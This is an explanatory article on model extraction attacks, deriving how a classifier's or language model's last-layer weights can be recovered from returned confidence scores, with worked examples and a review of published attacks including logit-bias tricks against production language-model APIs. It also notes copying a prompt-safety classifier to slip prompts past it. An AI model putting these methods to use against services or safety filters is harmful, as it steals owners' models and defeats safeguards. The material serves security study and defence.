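# Recovering a neural network's last layer from its confidence scores

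## What does a classifier's last layer compute, and what can an attacker see?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a mail filter sorts messages into advertising, fraud and personal mail, and an image classifier picks one of perhaps a thousand kinds of object. The program's behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, which the owner sets by training it on examples. Training costs money and the examples may be private, so many owners keep the weights on a server and charge customers a small fee to send an input and get back an answer.

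Model extraction is the attempt to rebuild a model from its answers. Many services make this easier by returning confidence scores, the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes, along with the predicted class. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) treated each score as an equation in the unknown weights and solved the system. This equation-solving attack gave them near-perfect copies of several small models. Large networks have too many weights to solve for all at once, and later researchers targeted only the last layer.

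### One input through a small classifier

A toy mail filter sorts messages into three classes using two counts, links and exclamation marks. A message with three links and one exclamation mark has the input x = (3, 1). The lower layer has two units. The first subtracts the exclamation marks from the links and gets 2, and the second copies the number of exclamation marks, 1. Each unit then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative result with zero and so changes nothing here. The result, h = (2, 1), is the feature vector, the numbers that the lower layers pass to the last layer.

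The last fully connected layer has one row of weights and one bias for each class. It computes each class's logit by taking the dot product of that class's row with the layer's input, h, and adding the bias. For all classes together, the logits are Wh + b, where W is the matrix of weight rows and b is the vector of biases.

| Class | Row of W | Bias | Logit | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
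| advertising | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.665 |
| fraud | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.245 |
| personal | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.090 |

Logits can be any size and any sign, so the model uses softmax to turn them into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so class i with logit zᵢ receives the score pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Here the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the scores in the table. The class with the highest score, advertising, becomes the label.

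Logistic regression, the simplest model relevant here, has no layers below its last layer, so its feature vector is the input itself. With two classes, it needs only one row of weights, and softmax reduces to the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Language models are also classifiers, but with far more classes. At every step, a language model chooses the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary, so each token is a class. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a small model with a feature vector of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, which makes a last layer of about 156 million weights. Language-model services usually return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the confidence scores. For the toy message these would be −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each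 is its logit minus 2.41, the logarithm of the sum 11.11, so taking logarithms undoes softmax except for one shared shift.

### What comes back from a query

A query is one input and the answer the service returns, and services differ a lot in how much they return. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list the possibilities from least to most informative: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. A service can also round the scores. The toy message's scores, rounded to one decimal place, would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and many slightly different sets of weights would produce those figures. The label alone reveals even less, since "advertising" could be the answer with a score of 0.4 or 0.99.

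In 2016, four of the five machine-learning platforms that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned confidence scores, all except PredictionIO. BigML reported them to five decimal places and Amazon to sixteen significant digits.

Commercial classifiers still return scores. *Outputs for real-time analysis*, part of AWS's documentation for its text classifier Comprehend, shows a sample response with a score of 0.39570000767707825. This is how 0.3957 looks after being stored in a 32-bit format, so the service seems to round scores to four decimals, and the later digits probably carry no information. The three scores in the sample add up to only 0.94, which suggests that the service also leaves out some classes.

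In practice, language model services have to leave out classes, since few customers want 150,000 numbers per token. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that services commonly return only the top 20, and Google Cloud lets the user choose how many to receive. The rows of W for the omitted tokens then affect the answer only through their combined share of the probability. That share can be sizeable. Nie and colleagues found that, in their small model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, tokens outside the top 20 held 17.6% of the probability on average.

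Some services withhold the scores. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduces log-probabilities to developers as a way to see the alternatives to the model's output and the probability of each. A provider that hides the scores from attackers also takes this use away from honest customers.

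### What the attacker knows beforehand

What an attacker can do depends on both the answer the model returns and what the attacker knows about the model.

Many attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) makes this assumption, specifying the architecture as the number of layers and the number of units in each. This gives the attacker the form of the equations but not the lower layers' weights. For the toy filter, the attacker knows that there are two inputs, two ReLU units and three classes, and can count the unknowns: six numbers in the lower layer and nine in the last. The attacker also knows the input (3, 1), having chosen it, but cannot compute the feature vector h = (2, 1) without the six lower-layer numbers. The equations for the last layer therefore multiply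 unknown weights by unknown features.

An attacker who has the lower layers can run them to compute h for any input, which leaves only the nine unknowns of the last layer to find. This situation is plausible because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, many image classifiers and language models start from a public pre-trained network, which the owner then adapts to a new task. If the owner trained only a new last layer and left the lower layers unchanged, anyone can download those lower layers. If the owner adjusted the lower layers too, the downloaded copy gives only an approximation of h, and the attacker may not know how accurate it is.

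Logistic regression has no lower layers, but a service can still hide the feature vector from an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the customer supplies the features, from indirect queries, in which the customer supplies raw data and the service converts it to features by its own rule. With indirect queries, the attacker must first work out that rule.

The least informed attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model, but may still be able to work out its architecture. Tramèr and colleagues describe a method called extract-and-test, in which the attacker guesses the model's form, runs the attack that suits it, and checks the copy against answers held back for testing. The same set of answers can be used for every guess, so a wrong guess takes computing time but no further queries.

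An attacker's knowledge of the model and the amount of detail in the model's answers can vary independently, and published attacks cover most combinations. The attacker in *Caliber* (2026) receives every logit but does not know the architecture. Ito and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture but receives only labels. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), the attacker receives only labels and does not know the architecture. A report that someone "extracted" a model is therefore little help in judging how exposed another model is unless it states what the attacker knew and received.

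### Recovering weights and copying behaviour

The word "extracted" can also refer to two different goals. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who want a substitute that gives similar answers from those who want the exact weights. The equation-solving attack is meant to recover the weights. In a retraining attack, the attacker imitates the model's behaviour by collecting its answers and training a new model on them as labelled data. Developers use much the same procedure, called distillation, to make small models from large ones, though *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that many providers forbid customers to distil theirs.

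In a network with hidden layers, different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose the toy filter's owner doubled every weight that feeds the first ReLU unit, which would change the feature vector to (4, 1), and halved the first column of W. The logits would still be 2, 1 and 0, and every other input would also get the same answer as before, so an attacker couldn't tell the two versions apart by querying them. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that exact recovery is impossible for such networks. An attacker can at best recover a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same output on every possible input. The last layer's weights have a definite meaning only relative to a particular feature vector, which is another reason it matters so much whether the attacker has the layers below.

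Tramèr and colleagues use two measures to judge a copy by its behaviour. Let f be the original and f̂ the copy, and let d(f(x), f̂(x)) be 0 if both predict the same class for x and 1 otherwise.

- The test error, R_test = (1/|D|) Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)), averages over a test set D of ordinary inputs, distributed like the training data.
- The uniform error, R_unif, is the same average over a set U of inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole input space. They found 10,000 inputs enough for a stable figure.

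One minus either error is the agreement between the copy and the original on those inputs. Both errors compare the copy with the original rather than with the true labels, so a copy that corrects the original's mistakes has a higher error. When the scores matter as well as the labels, Tramèr and colleagues replace d with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores.

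The two errors can differ greatly. Jagielski and colleagues took a classifier for small pictures of clothing and trained copies of it on its answers. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test pictures but on only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. Starting the copies from the same random initial weights as the original and showing them the data in the same order raised these figures only to 93.7% and 65.7%. Training had made the copies match the original on inputs that look like clothing, but random inputs look like static. A copy with the same weights as the original would give the same answer on every input.

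Agreement between a copy and the original depends on the inputs used to compare them, so high agreement on one set is weak evidence about another. For this reason, the uniform error is not simply a stricter test. Few customers send random noise to an image classifier. And if a detector raises the alarm on one random input in ten thousand, a program that never raises the alarm matches it with a uniform error of only 0.01%.

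### Why anyone would bother

How good a copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants it for. Tramèr and colleagues name three motives.

The simplest motive for extracting a model is to avoid fees. In 2016 Google let model owners charge other users for predictions, at no less than $0.50 per thousand queries. Anyone who wanted more predictions than the attack used could save money by extracting the model and running the copy themselves. The platform could also lose money if a customer trained a large model on its hardware, extracted it, and never paid the prediction fees meant to cover the training. A copy with low test error is enough for this purpose, because the attacker wants good answers on ordinary inputs and doesn't need the weights themselves.

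An attacker may instead want the training data, which can include medical records or photographs of faces. Earlier researchers reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by searching for the input that the model most confidently identified as a given person. This search works best when the attacker has the model's weights, so the attacker can extract them first.

The remaining motive is evasion. Spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors depend on their targets not knowing exactly which inputs they flag, and an attacker with a faithful copy can privately test modified inputs until one gets through. The same applies to Amazon's ready-made classifier that sorts prompts for generative AI into safe and unsafe. According to AWS's *ClassifyDocument* reference page, it returns a confidence score between zero and one for each class. Someone trying to get a prompt past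 it needs a copy that is accurate near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and average agreement on ordinary prompts may be a poor measure of accuracy there.

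## How do confidence scores become equations in the weights?

Each confidence score depends on every weight in the last layer, and softmax makes this dependence nonlinear. Taking logarithms turns the scores into linear equations. An attacker who knows the feature vectors can solve these equations for the weights, apart from one ambiguity that never affects the scores.

### Two classes

A two-class logistic regression computes z = w·x + b from its input x and returns p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for one class and 1 − p for the other. Dividing 1 − p by p gives exp(−z), so the attacker can get z back from the score:

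w·x + b = ln(p/(1 − p))

The attacker chose x and can compute the right-hand side, so only the weights and the bias are unknown. If x has d features, there are d + 1 unknowns, and each query gives one linear equation in them.

Suppose a model with two features returns confidence scores of 0.6225 for the input (0, 0), 0.9241 for (1, 0) and 0.3775 for (0, 1). The log-odds of these scores are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The input (0, 0) gives the bias, b = 0.5. Subtracting it from the other two values gives the weights, w = (2, −1).

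Tramèr and colleagues point out that d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient if the inputs are linearly independent. Strictly, the vectors (1, x) must be independent, where the 1 is the coefficient of the bias, because d + 1 vectors of d numbers are always linearly dependent. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in a single batch request.

With fewer queries, infinitely many models fit all the answers. *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (2026) shows that, for logistic models with m parameters of limited size, an attacker with only B exact answers has a worst-case expected error at least proportional to (m − B)/(m + 2). This holds even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

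### More than two classes

With c classes, the sum in softmax's denominator contains every weight in the layer, but it is the same for all the scores in one answer. Dividing one score by another therefore cancels it, and taking logarithms leaves a difference of two logits:

ln pᵢ − ln p₁ = (wᵢ − w₁)·h + (bᵢ − b₁)

Here wᵢ is the row of W for class i, and class 1 is the reference class. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) derives an attack from this equation and applies it to text classifiers built on the public language model BERT.

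Each query gives c − 1 of these equations, one for every class except the reference. They all contain the same h, so the queries that determine one class's weights also determine the others'. If the feature vector has n numbers, n + 1 independent feature vectors are enough to determine the whole layer, regardless of the number of classes. The small language model of Nie and colleagues has 1,024 features, so an attacker who knew the feature vectors and received every score could determine the whole last layer, up to the ambiguity, from 1,025 answers.

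The equations are linear only because the attacker knows h. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Extraction meets Distillation* that recovering a whole deep network from numerical outputs is not an ordinary linear regression problem.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues set each softmax formula equal to the returned score instead of taking logarithms of score ratios. They described the resulting system as non-linear with "no analytic solution" and solved it numerically. Their program searched for the weights that minimise a loss measuring the mismatch between the copy's scores and the original's. They added a penalty on large weights, which gives the loss a single minimum that the search is sure to reach.

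For softmax, the log-ratio equation gives an analytic solution, up to the ambiguity. The attacker also knows in advance how many queries to send, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had to try several budgets. A softmax layer that returns all its scores takes fewer queries than the one to four per parameter that Zhao and colleagues give for equation solving in their survey. For example, a model with five classes and 105 features has 530 parameters, and the linear method needs 106 queries, or one for every five parameters.

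Minimising a loss still has advantages. Any program that trains logistic regression can do it with small changes, and it works even when a score is zero and so has no logarithm. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues note that their attack is close to ordinary softmax regression. But the attacker is trying to recover existing parameters from as few answers as possible, rather than find the parameters that best fit noisy data, as a statistician would.

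### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two features and three classes. Its weight rows are w₁ = (0.5, 1), w₂ = (1.5, 0) and w₃ = (0, 3), and its biases are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.1. The attacker knows none of these nine numbers but can obtain the scores for three known feature vectors. The attacker calculates the last two columns below from those scores, rounded to one decimal place.

| h | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | ln(p₂/p₁) | ln(p₃/p₁) |
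|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2950 | 0.4864 | 0.2186 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1686 | 0.7556 | 0.0758 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1412 | 0.0857 | 0.7731 | −0.5 | 1.7 |

At h = (0, 0) the weights contribute nothing, so the top row gives the bias differences, b₂ − b₁ = 0.5 and b₃ − b₁ = −0.3. Moving to h = (1, 0) adds the difference between the classes' weights on the first feature. The log-ratio for class 2 rises by 1, from 0.5 to 1.5, and the one for class 3 falls by 0.5, from −0.3 to −0.8. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes them by −1 and 2. The attacker now has w₂ − w₁ = (1, −1) and w₃ − w₁ = (−0.5, 2), which match the true weights.

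To build a working copy, the attacker sets w₁ and b₁ to zero and uses the differences as the other rows and biases. For a new feature vector, (1, 1), the original's logits are 1.7, 2.2 and 2.9, and the copy's are 0, 0.5 and 1.2. Softmax turns both sets of logits into the same confidence scores, 0.1675, 0.2762 and 0.5562.

### What the scores cannot reveal

The attacker in this example found six numbers, but the layer has nine. The missing three are the two entries of w₁ and the number b₁, and no further queries would reveal them.

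To see why, add the same vector v to every row of W and the same number s to every bias. For any feature vector h, every logit then rises by the same amount, k = v·h + s. Softmax multiplies each exponential by exp(k) and also multiplies their sum by exp(k), so the scores stay exactly as they were:

exp(zᵢ + k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + k) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The amount k can differ from one input to the next, and the scores still give no sign of it.

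Full scores determine the layer except for this common shift. If two layers give the same scores for every feature vector, their log-ratios are equal, so wᵢ − w₁ and bᵢ − b₁ are the same in both layers for every class i. The rows of the two layers therefore differ by one vector shared by all classes, and the biases differ by one shared number. A layer has c(n + 1) parameters, and the scores determine (c − 1)(n + 1) of them.

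The shift changes no score, so an attacker who wants a working copy can use any value for it. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh call the extra parameters redundant. With two classes, for example, only the difference w₁ − w₂ affects the scores, so logistic regression needs just one row of weights.

Setting the reference row to zero is one convention for choosing among the equivalent layers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) instead subtracts the average log-probability from each one, which amounts to choosing the layer whose rows sum to zero.

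The shift doesn't protect the lower layers either. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack on whole networks that needs raw logits. (PReLU is a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.) To run the attack on scores, the attacker treats ln(pᵢ/p₁) as the logit of an equivalent network, whose last layer is the original one with the first class's row subtracted from every row. The equivalent network has the same lower layers as the original.

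The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) use this rounding to recover the missing shift from a language-model service that returns only the chosen token but lets customers add a bias to any token's logit. Their method works because 32-bit floating-point numbers are further apart as they get larger. The spacing is 2⁻¹⁹ just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ just above.

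In one of Chen and Gong's examples, two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give the same probabilities. The customer adds 2 to the leading token's logit and slightly more than 4 to the other's. In the lower pair, the excess over 4 survives rounding and the second token wins. In the higher pair, the sums reach 32, where representable numbers are spaced further apart, so rounding removes the excess and the tokens tie. If the tie-breaking rule favours the leading token, the customer sees that token instead. By repeating such comparisons, Chen and Gong could recover a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries, given a known range for the logits. A customer who already has all the logit differences can use one recovered logit to calculate the rest for that input.

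This matters only to someone who wants the logits or weights themselves. In Chen and Gong's tests, subtracting the largest logit before adding the customer's bias removed the leak.

### Which queries to send

The equations have a single solution for the differences only if the queries are varied enough. If H is the matrix with a row (1, h) for each query's feature vector h, the attacker needs H to have rank n + 1, meaning that n + 1 of its rows are linearly independent. A query whose row is a linear combination of earlier rows gives an equation the attacker could already have worked out.

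An attacker who queries a logistic regression model directly can choose suitable inputs, but choosing a feature vector h in a deep network requires finding an input that produces it, which is hard. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that the attacker only needs to know the feature vectors, rather than choose them. If n feature vectors are drawn at random from an n-dimensional cube, they are linearly independent with probability 1, because each new draw has zero probability of landing in the subspace that the earlier ones span.

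Real feature vectors can leave some weights undetermined, which is less likely with random draws from a cube. In the toy mail filter, if every test message has more exclamation marks than links, the first ReLU unit always outputs zero, so its weights in the last layer never enter the equations. The problem is harder to fix when a model represents the day of the week as seven features, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The seven always add up to 1, which is also the value of the bias entry, so valid inputs can never separate the bias from a constant added to all seven weights. The copy would still be right on valid inputs, but it could be wrong on an input with two days set to 1.

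Full rank is enough in exact arithmetic, but returned scores have limited precision, and the choice of queries determines how much error this causes in the recovered weights. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) bounds this error for a softmax layer on public features. If no log-ratio is off by more than η, the error in each recovered row is at most ‖H⁻¹‖ · √m · η, where H is the square matrix of queries, ‖H⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which H⁻¹ can stretch a vector, and m is the number of unknowns per class.

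For the three queries in the worked example, the bound is about 3.3η. With four-decimal scores, the log-ratios are off by less than 0.001, and solving the equations gives weights within 0.001 of the truth. If the query at (0, 1) is replaced with one at (1, 0.001), very close to the query at (1, 0), the rank is still 3. But the bound grows to about 2,450η, because the attacker has to divide a tiny change in the log-ratios by 0.001. The estimated differences for the second feature become −0.990 and 2.042 instead of −1 and 2. At (1, 0.0001), the service returns the same four-decimal scores as at (1, 0), so the attacker would conclude that both of these differences are zero.

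Spreading the queries out helps, but only up to a point. Yao notes that the bound is useful for rounded scores only if the scores stay away from zero. A small error δ in a score p changes its logarithm by about δ/p. Rounding to four decimals can shift a score by up to 0.00005. That changes the logarithm by 0.0007 if the score is 0.0758, but by 0.05 if it is 0.001. At h = (0, 10), the example layer would return 0, 0 and 1, and the attacker could not compute any log-ratio. Good queries therefore differ clearly from each other but still give every class a reasonable probability.

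Attackers also send more queries than they have unknowns. Rounding then makes the equations slightly inconsistent, so no set of weights satisfies all of them. The usual remedy is least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors. If D is the matrix of log-ratios, with one row per query and one column per class other than the reference, the solution is

(HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀD

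Each column of the solution contains the bias and weight differences for one class. Independent errors partly cancel, so with similar queries the typical error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used more than the minimum of n + 1 queries because solving with only the minimum can be numerically unstable. Some providers deliberately round scores as a defence, which makes extra queries even more important.

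### Scores that do not come from softmax

Some classifiers produce scores that look like softmax's but come from a different formula. In the one-vs-rest method, the owner trains a separate two-class logistic regression to distinguish each class from all the others. The model applies the logistic function, σ, to each logit and divides the results by their sum so they add up to one.

Dividing one score by another still cancels the sum, but the logarithm of the ratio is no longer a difference of logits:

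ln pᵢ − ln p₁ = (zᵢ − z₁) − ln(1 + exp(zᵢ)) + ln(1 + exp(z₁))

The last two terms are nonlinear in the weights. If the example layer used one-vs-rest scores, ln(p₂/p₁) would be 0.195 at h = (0, 0), 0.298 at (1, 0) and 0.239 at (2, 0). With softmax, it would be 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 at the same points, rising by 1 at each step.

If the service returned each σ(zᵢ) before dividing by the sum, the attacker could invert σ for each class separately, as in the two-class case. But the division hides the sum, so every query adds a new unknown. A numerical search like that of Tramèr and colleagues is therefore the natural method.

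Unlike softmax scores, one-vs-rest scores change when the same number is added to every logit. At h = (0, 0) the example layer's scores would be 0.325, 0.395 and 0.281, and adding 1 to every logit would change them to 0.331, 0.364 and 0.306. The attacker can therefore hope to recover the rows themselves, but needs more queries. Each answer still contains only c − 1 independent numbers, and there are now c(n + 1) unknowns, so the example layer needs at least five queries instead of three.

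### When the service returns only the top scores

When a service returns only the k highest scores, the log-ratio equation still holds for any two classes in the same answer, because the returned scores are still shares of the total over all classes. Each answer therefore gives k − 1 linear equations.

If only one class is missing, the attacker can find its score by subtracting the others from 1, so returning two scores out of three hides nothing. If more classes are missing, subtraction gives only the sum of their scores, which yields a nonlinear equation in all of their weights.

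An attacker needs 513 queries to recover a layer with 1,000 classes and 512 features if the service returns every score. If it returns only the top five, each answer gives four linear equations towards 512,487 unknown differences, so the attacker needs at least 128,122 queries using these equations alone. That number suffices only if every class reaches the top five often enough, and a class that never does contributes no linear equations.

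The answers to different queries must also share at least two classes. If one query returns classes 1 and 2 and another returns classes 3 and 4, they have no logit difference in common. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* reports that this happened often when the attacker searched between two random inputs. The paper proposes moving the two inputs towards each other until the answers share at least two classes, but this takes more queries and can fail.

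Some language-model services have offered an easier way round the limit. Their customers could add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used it to bring hidden tokens into the top five. The attacker adds a large bias B to token i and compares it with a reference token R, usually the most likely one, which stays in the answer. If p′ denotes the scores after the bias, then

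zᵢ − z_R = ln p′ᵢ − ln p′_R − B

Each answer gives scores for the reference token and four others, so Finlayson and colleagues calculate that a full set of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. They also derived a formula that needs no reference token and takes only 20,000 queries, but it proved numerically unstable because it relies on the probability left over for the unbiased tokens, which a large bias pushes towards zero.

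A single score, the log-probability of the most likely token, can be enough to find another token's. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a search for the smallest bias that makes a chosen token overtake the most likely one. Subtracting that bias from the most likely token's log-probability gives the chosen token's. Each query halves the range in which the bias could lie.

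Carlini and colleagues showed that an attack is possible even if the only bias allowed is −1. Lowering one token's logit raises the top token's score by an amount that depends on how much probability the lowered token had. In the example layer at h = (0, 0), class 2 leads with 0.4864. Lowering class 3's logit by 1 raises this to 0.5644. The old score divided by the new one is 0.8618, and (1 − 0.8618)/(1 − 1/e) gives 0.2186, which is class 3's original score. This method is much less precise than reading a token's score directly. In their tests it recovered logits to about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 bits for the method with a reference token.

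All of these workarounds recover the missing scores, so the attacker can then use the log-ratio equations as before. They depend on customers being able to bias tokens, which OpenAI and Google restricted after Carlini and colleagues reported their attack.

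## What did Tramèr and colleagues recover, and with how many queries?

Tramèr and colleagues presented the equation-solving attack at a security conference in August 2016. Most of their targets were models they had trained themselves to stand in for a company's private ones. They used thirteen classification tasks, four with artificial data and the others with data that included survey answers, handwritten digits and census records. They scaled numeric features to lie between −1 and 1 and turned each categorical feature into zeros and ones. They trained on a random 70% of each data set and used the rest to measure test error. In these local tests, the attacker knew the type of model, picked random inputs in advance and received every confidence score unrounded.

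### Logistic and softmax regression

The researchers trained logistic regression models for the six tasks that had two classes. The attacker needs one more query than the number of features, which came to 41 queries on average. Four of the six models had ten features or fewer. The largest, which classified mushrooms, had 112 features and took 113 queries. Every copy predicted the same class as its original on all test inputs and all random inputs, and the total variation distance between their scores was below 10⁻⁹.

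Tramèr and colleagues put the price of such an attack on Google's platform at under ten cents, regardless of the size of the training set. They needed 109 queries to copy a model that predicted income from Adult, a data set of 48,842 people.

With more than two classes, the researchers searched for the weights numerically. They gave the fullest results for the Adult data with race as the class to predict. This task has five classes and 105 features, so softmax regression and a one-vs-rest model each have 5 × 106 = 530 unknowns. The researchers also trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. The times below are for solving the equations on a two-core laptop.

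| Model | Unknowns | Queries | Agreement, test inputs | Agreement, random inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% | 2.6 s |
| Softmax | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% | 3.1 s |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 265 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 2.8 s |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% | 3.5 s |
| Network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% | 155 s |
| Network | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% | 168 s |
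| Network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% | 195 s |
| Network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% | 89 s |

For softmax regression, 265 queries were more than enough in principle. Each answer contains four independent numbers, so the attacker had 1,060 equations for the 424 differences that the scores determine. The few remaining errors probably came from the numerical search, which stops when the fit is good enough and penalizes large weights.

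In all seven tasks with more than two classes, one query per unknown parameter was enough to make copies that agreed perfectly with the original models on the tested inputs, with total variation distances below 10⁻⁷. This took 260 queries on average and 650 for the largest model, which recognised handwritten digits. An attacker could have copied the seven softmax models with 49 queries on average by taking logarithms of score ratios instead.

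### A network with a hidden layer

The neural network was harder to copy than softmax regression. With one query for every two unknowns, the network's copy disagreed with the original on 5.7% of random inputs, compared with 0.25% for the regression. It took five queries per unknown for the network's copy to agree with the original on 99.96% of the test inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. There are enough equations, since 1,112 answers contain 4,448 independent numbers, twice the number of unknowns. For softmax regression, the loss with its penalty is convex, or bowl-shaped, so the search always reaches the single minimum. The network's loss is not convex, so the search can stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a better fit exists further away.

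The loss is not convex (bowl-shaped) because the last layer's unknown weights multiply features that depend on the hidden layer's unknown weights. For example, if a model with one weight in each layer, a and b, outputs abx, and the true product ab is 1, then a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, a and b are both 0 and the model outputs zero for every input, so the loss is higher there than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function.

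Local minima may be only part of the explanation, because the searches with fewer queries may have run out of passes before settling. The researchers allowed 1,000 passes over the answers. The search with 11,125 queries settled after 490, and those with fewer queries took longer.

Over the seven tasks, networks with 20 hidden units took an average of 5,410 queries (five per unknown) for more than 99.9% agreement, and 54,100 (fifty per unknown) for agreement on every tested input. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) gives a range of one to four queries per parameter for the attack to produce perfect copies, depending on the type of model, but this is too low for the networks.

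In all these attacks, the attacker assumed the right type of model. Tramèr and colleagues also tried to copy the softmax model for race with a network of 1,000 hidden units, as an attacker might who didn't know the original's type. With 5,300 queries, ten times as many as the softmax copy needed, the network matched 99.5% of the labels. Its scores differed from the original's by a total variation distance of about 10⁻², compared with less than 10⁻⁷ for the softmax copy.

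### The last layer or the whole network?

When Tramèr and colleagues attacked neural networks in 2016, they searched for the weights of both layers together and measured how often the copy agreed with the original. They did not report how close the copy's weights were to the original's. But later authors often describe the attack as recovering a network's exact weights. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, for example, lists multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers, like the one above) among the models whose parameters the attack reveals.

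Less than 5% of those parameters belong to the last layer. The hidden layer has 105 × 20 weights and 20 biases, or 2,120 unknowns, and the last layer has 20 × 5 weights and 5 biases, or 105. The attacker could not solve the linear equations for these 105 alone, because the feature vectors depended on the other 2,120.

A copy can match the original's outputs perfectly and still have different weights. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change any output. Twenty units have 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and the search could end at any of them.

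Several other papers describe the attack on networks more accurately. Jagielski and colleagues classify it as learning rather than direct recovery. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) says that Tramèr and colleagues solved a linear system for logistic regression, but for networks they trained a copy on the original's outputs. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes the weights from such training as "accurate but not necessarily precise". In practice, the attack differs little from a retraining attack that uses confidence scores.

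The 2016 attack is therefore strictly a last-layer attack only for logistic and softmax regression, where the last layer is the whole model. For softmax regression, the attacker may recover the original weights, even though the common shift cannot be determined from the scores. Among all layers that give the same scores, a penalty on the squared weights is smallest for the one whose rows sum to zero. If the owner trained the original with such a penalty, its rows also sum to zero, and an attacker who uses the same kind of penalty gets the same weights, though not necessarily the same biases.

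Later researchers did isolate the last layer. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered it when the layers below were public. Carlini and colleagues, including Tramèr, extracted it directly, up to an unknown linear transformation, from language models whose lower layers were secret. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that attacks that work through a network from the input upwards also end by solving linear equations for the last layer. By then, the attacker has recovered the lower layers and can compute the feature vectors.

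### Attacks on live services

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models on Amazon's servers. They trained the models in their own accounts and extracted them through the ordinary prediction interface, because Amazon did not let owners download their models. Each prediction cost $0.0001.

For the handwritten digits model, Tramèr and colleagues switched off Amazon's optional processing of numeric inputs, which made the attack the same as the local one. The attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost about 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every tested input.

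By default, Amazon converted inputs to features using a rule that its documentation only partly described. The service turned a categorical input, such as the day of the week, into zeros and ones. It also divided the range of each numeric input into bins with equal numbers of training examples, and gave the model one binary feature per bin. To compute these features and write down the equations, an attacker has to know where the bins begin and end.

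The researchers found the boundaries by varying one input while holding the others fixed. The score is constant within a bin and changes when the input crosses into a bin with a different weight. If two values give different scores, at least one boundary lies between them, and a query at the midpoint narrows down where. On a range from 0 to 1, halving the interval ten times locates a boundary to within 0.001, the precision the researchers used. The boundaries also reveal how the training data are distributed.

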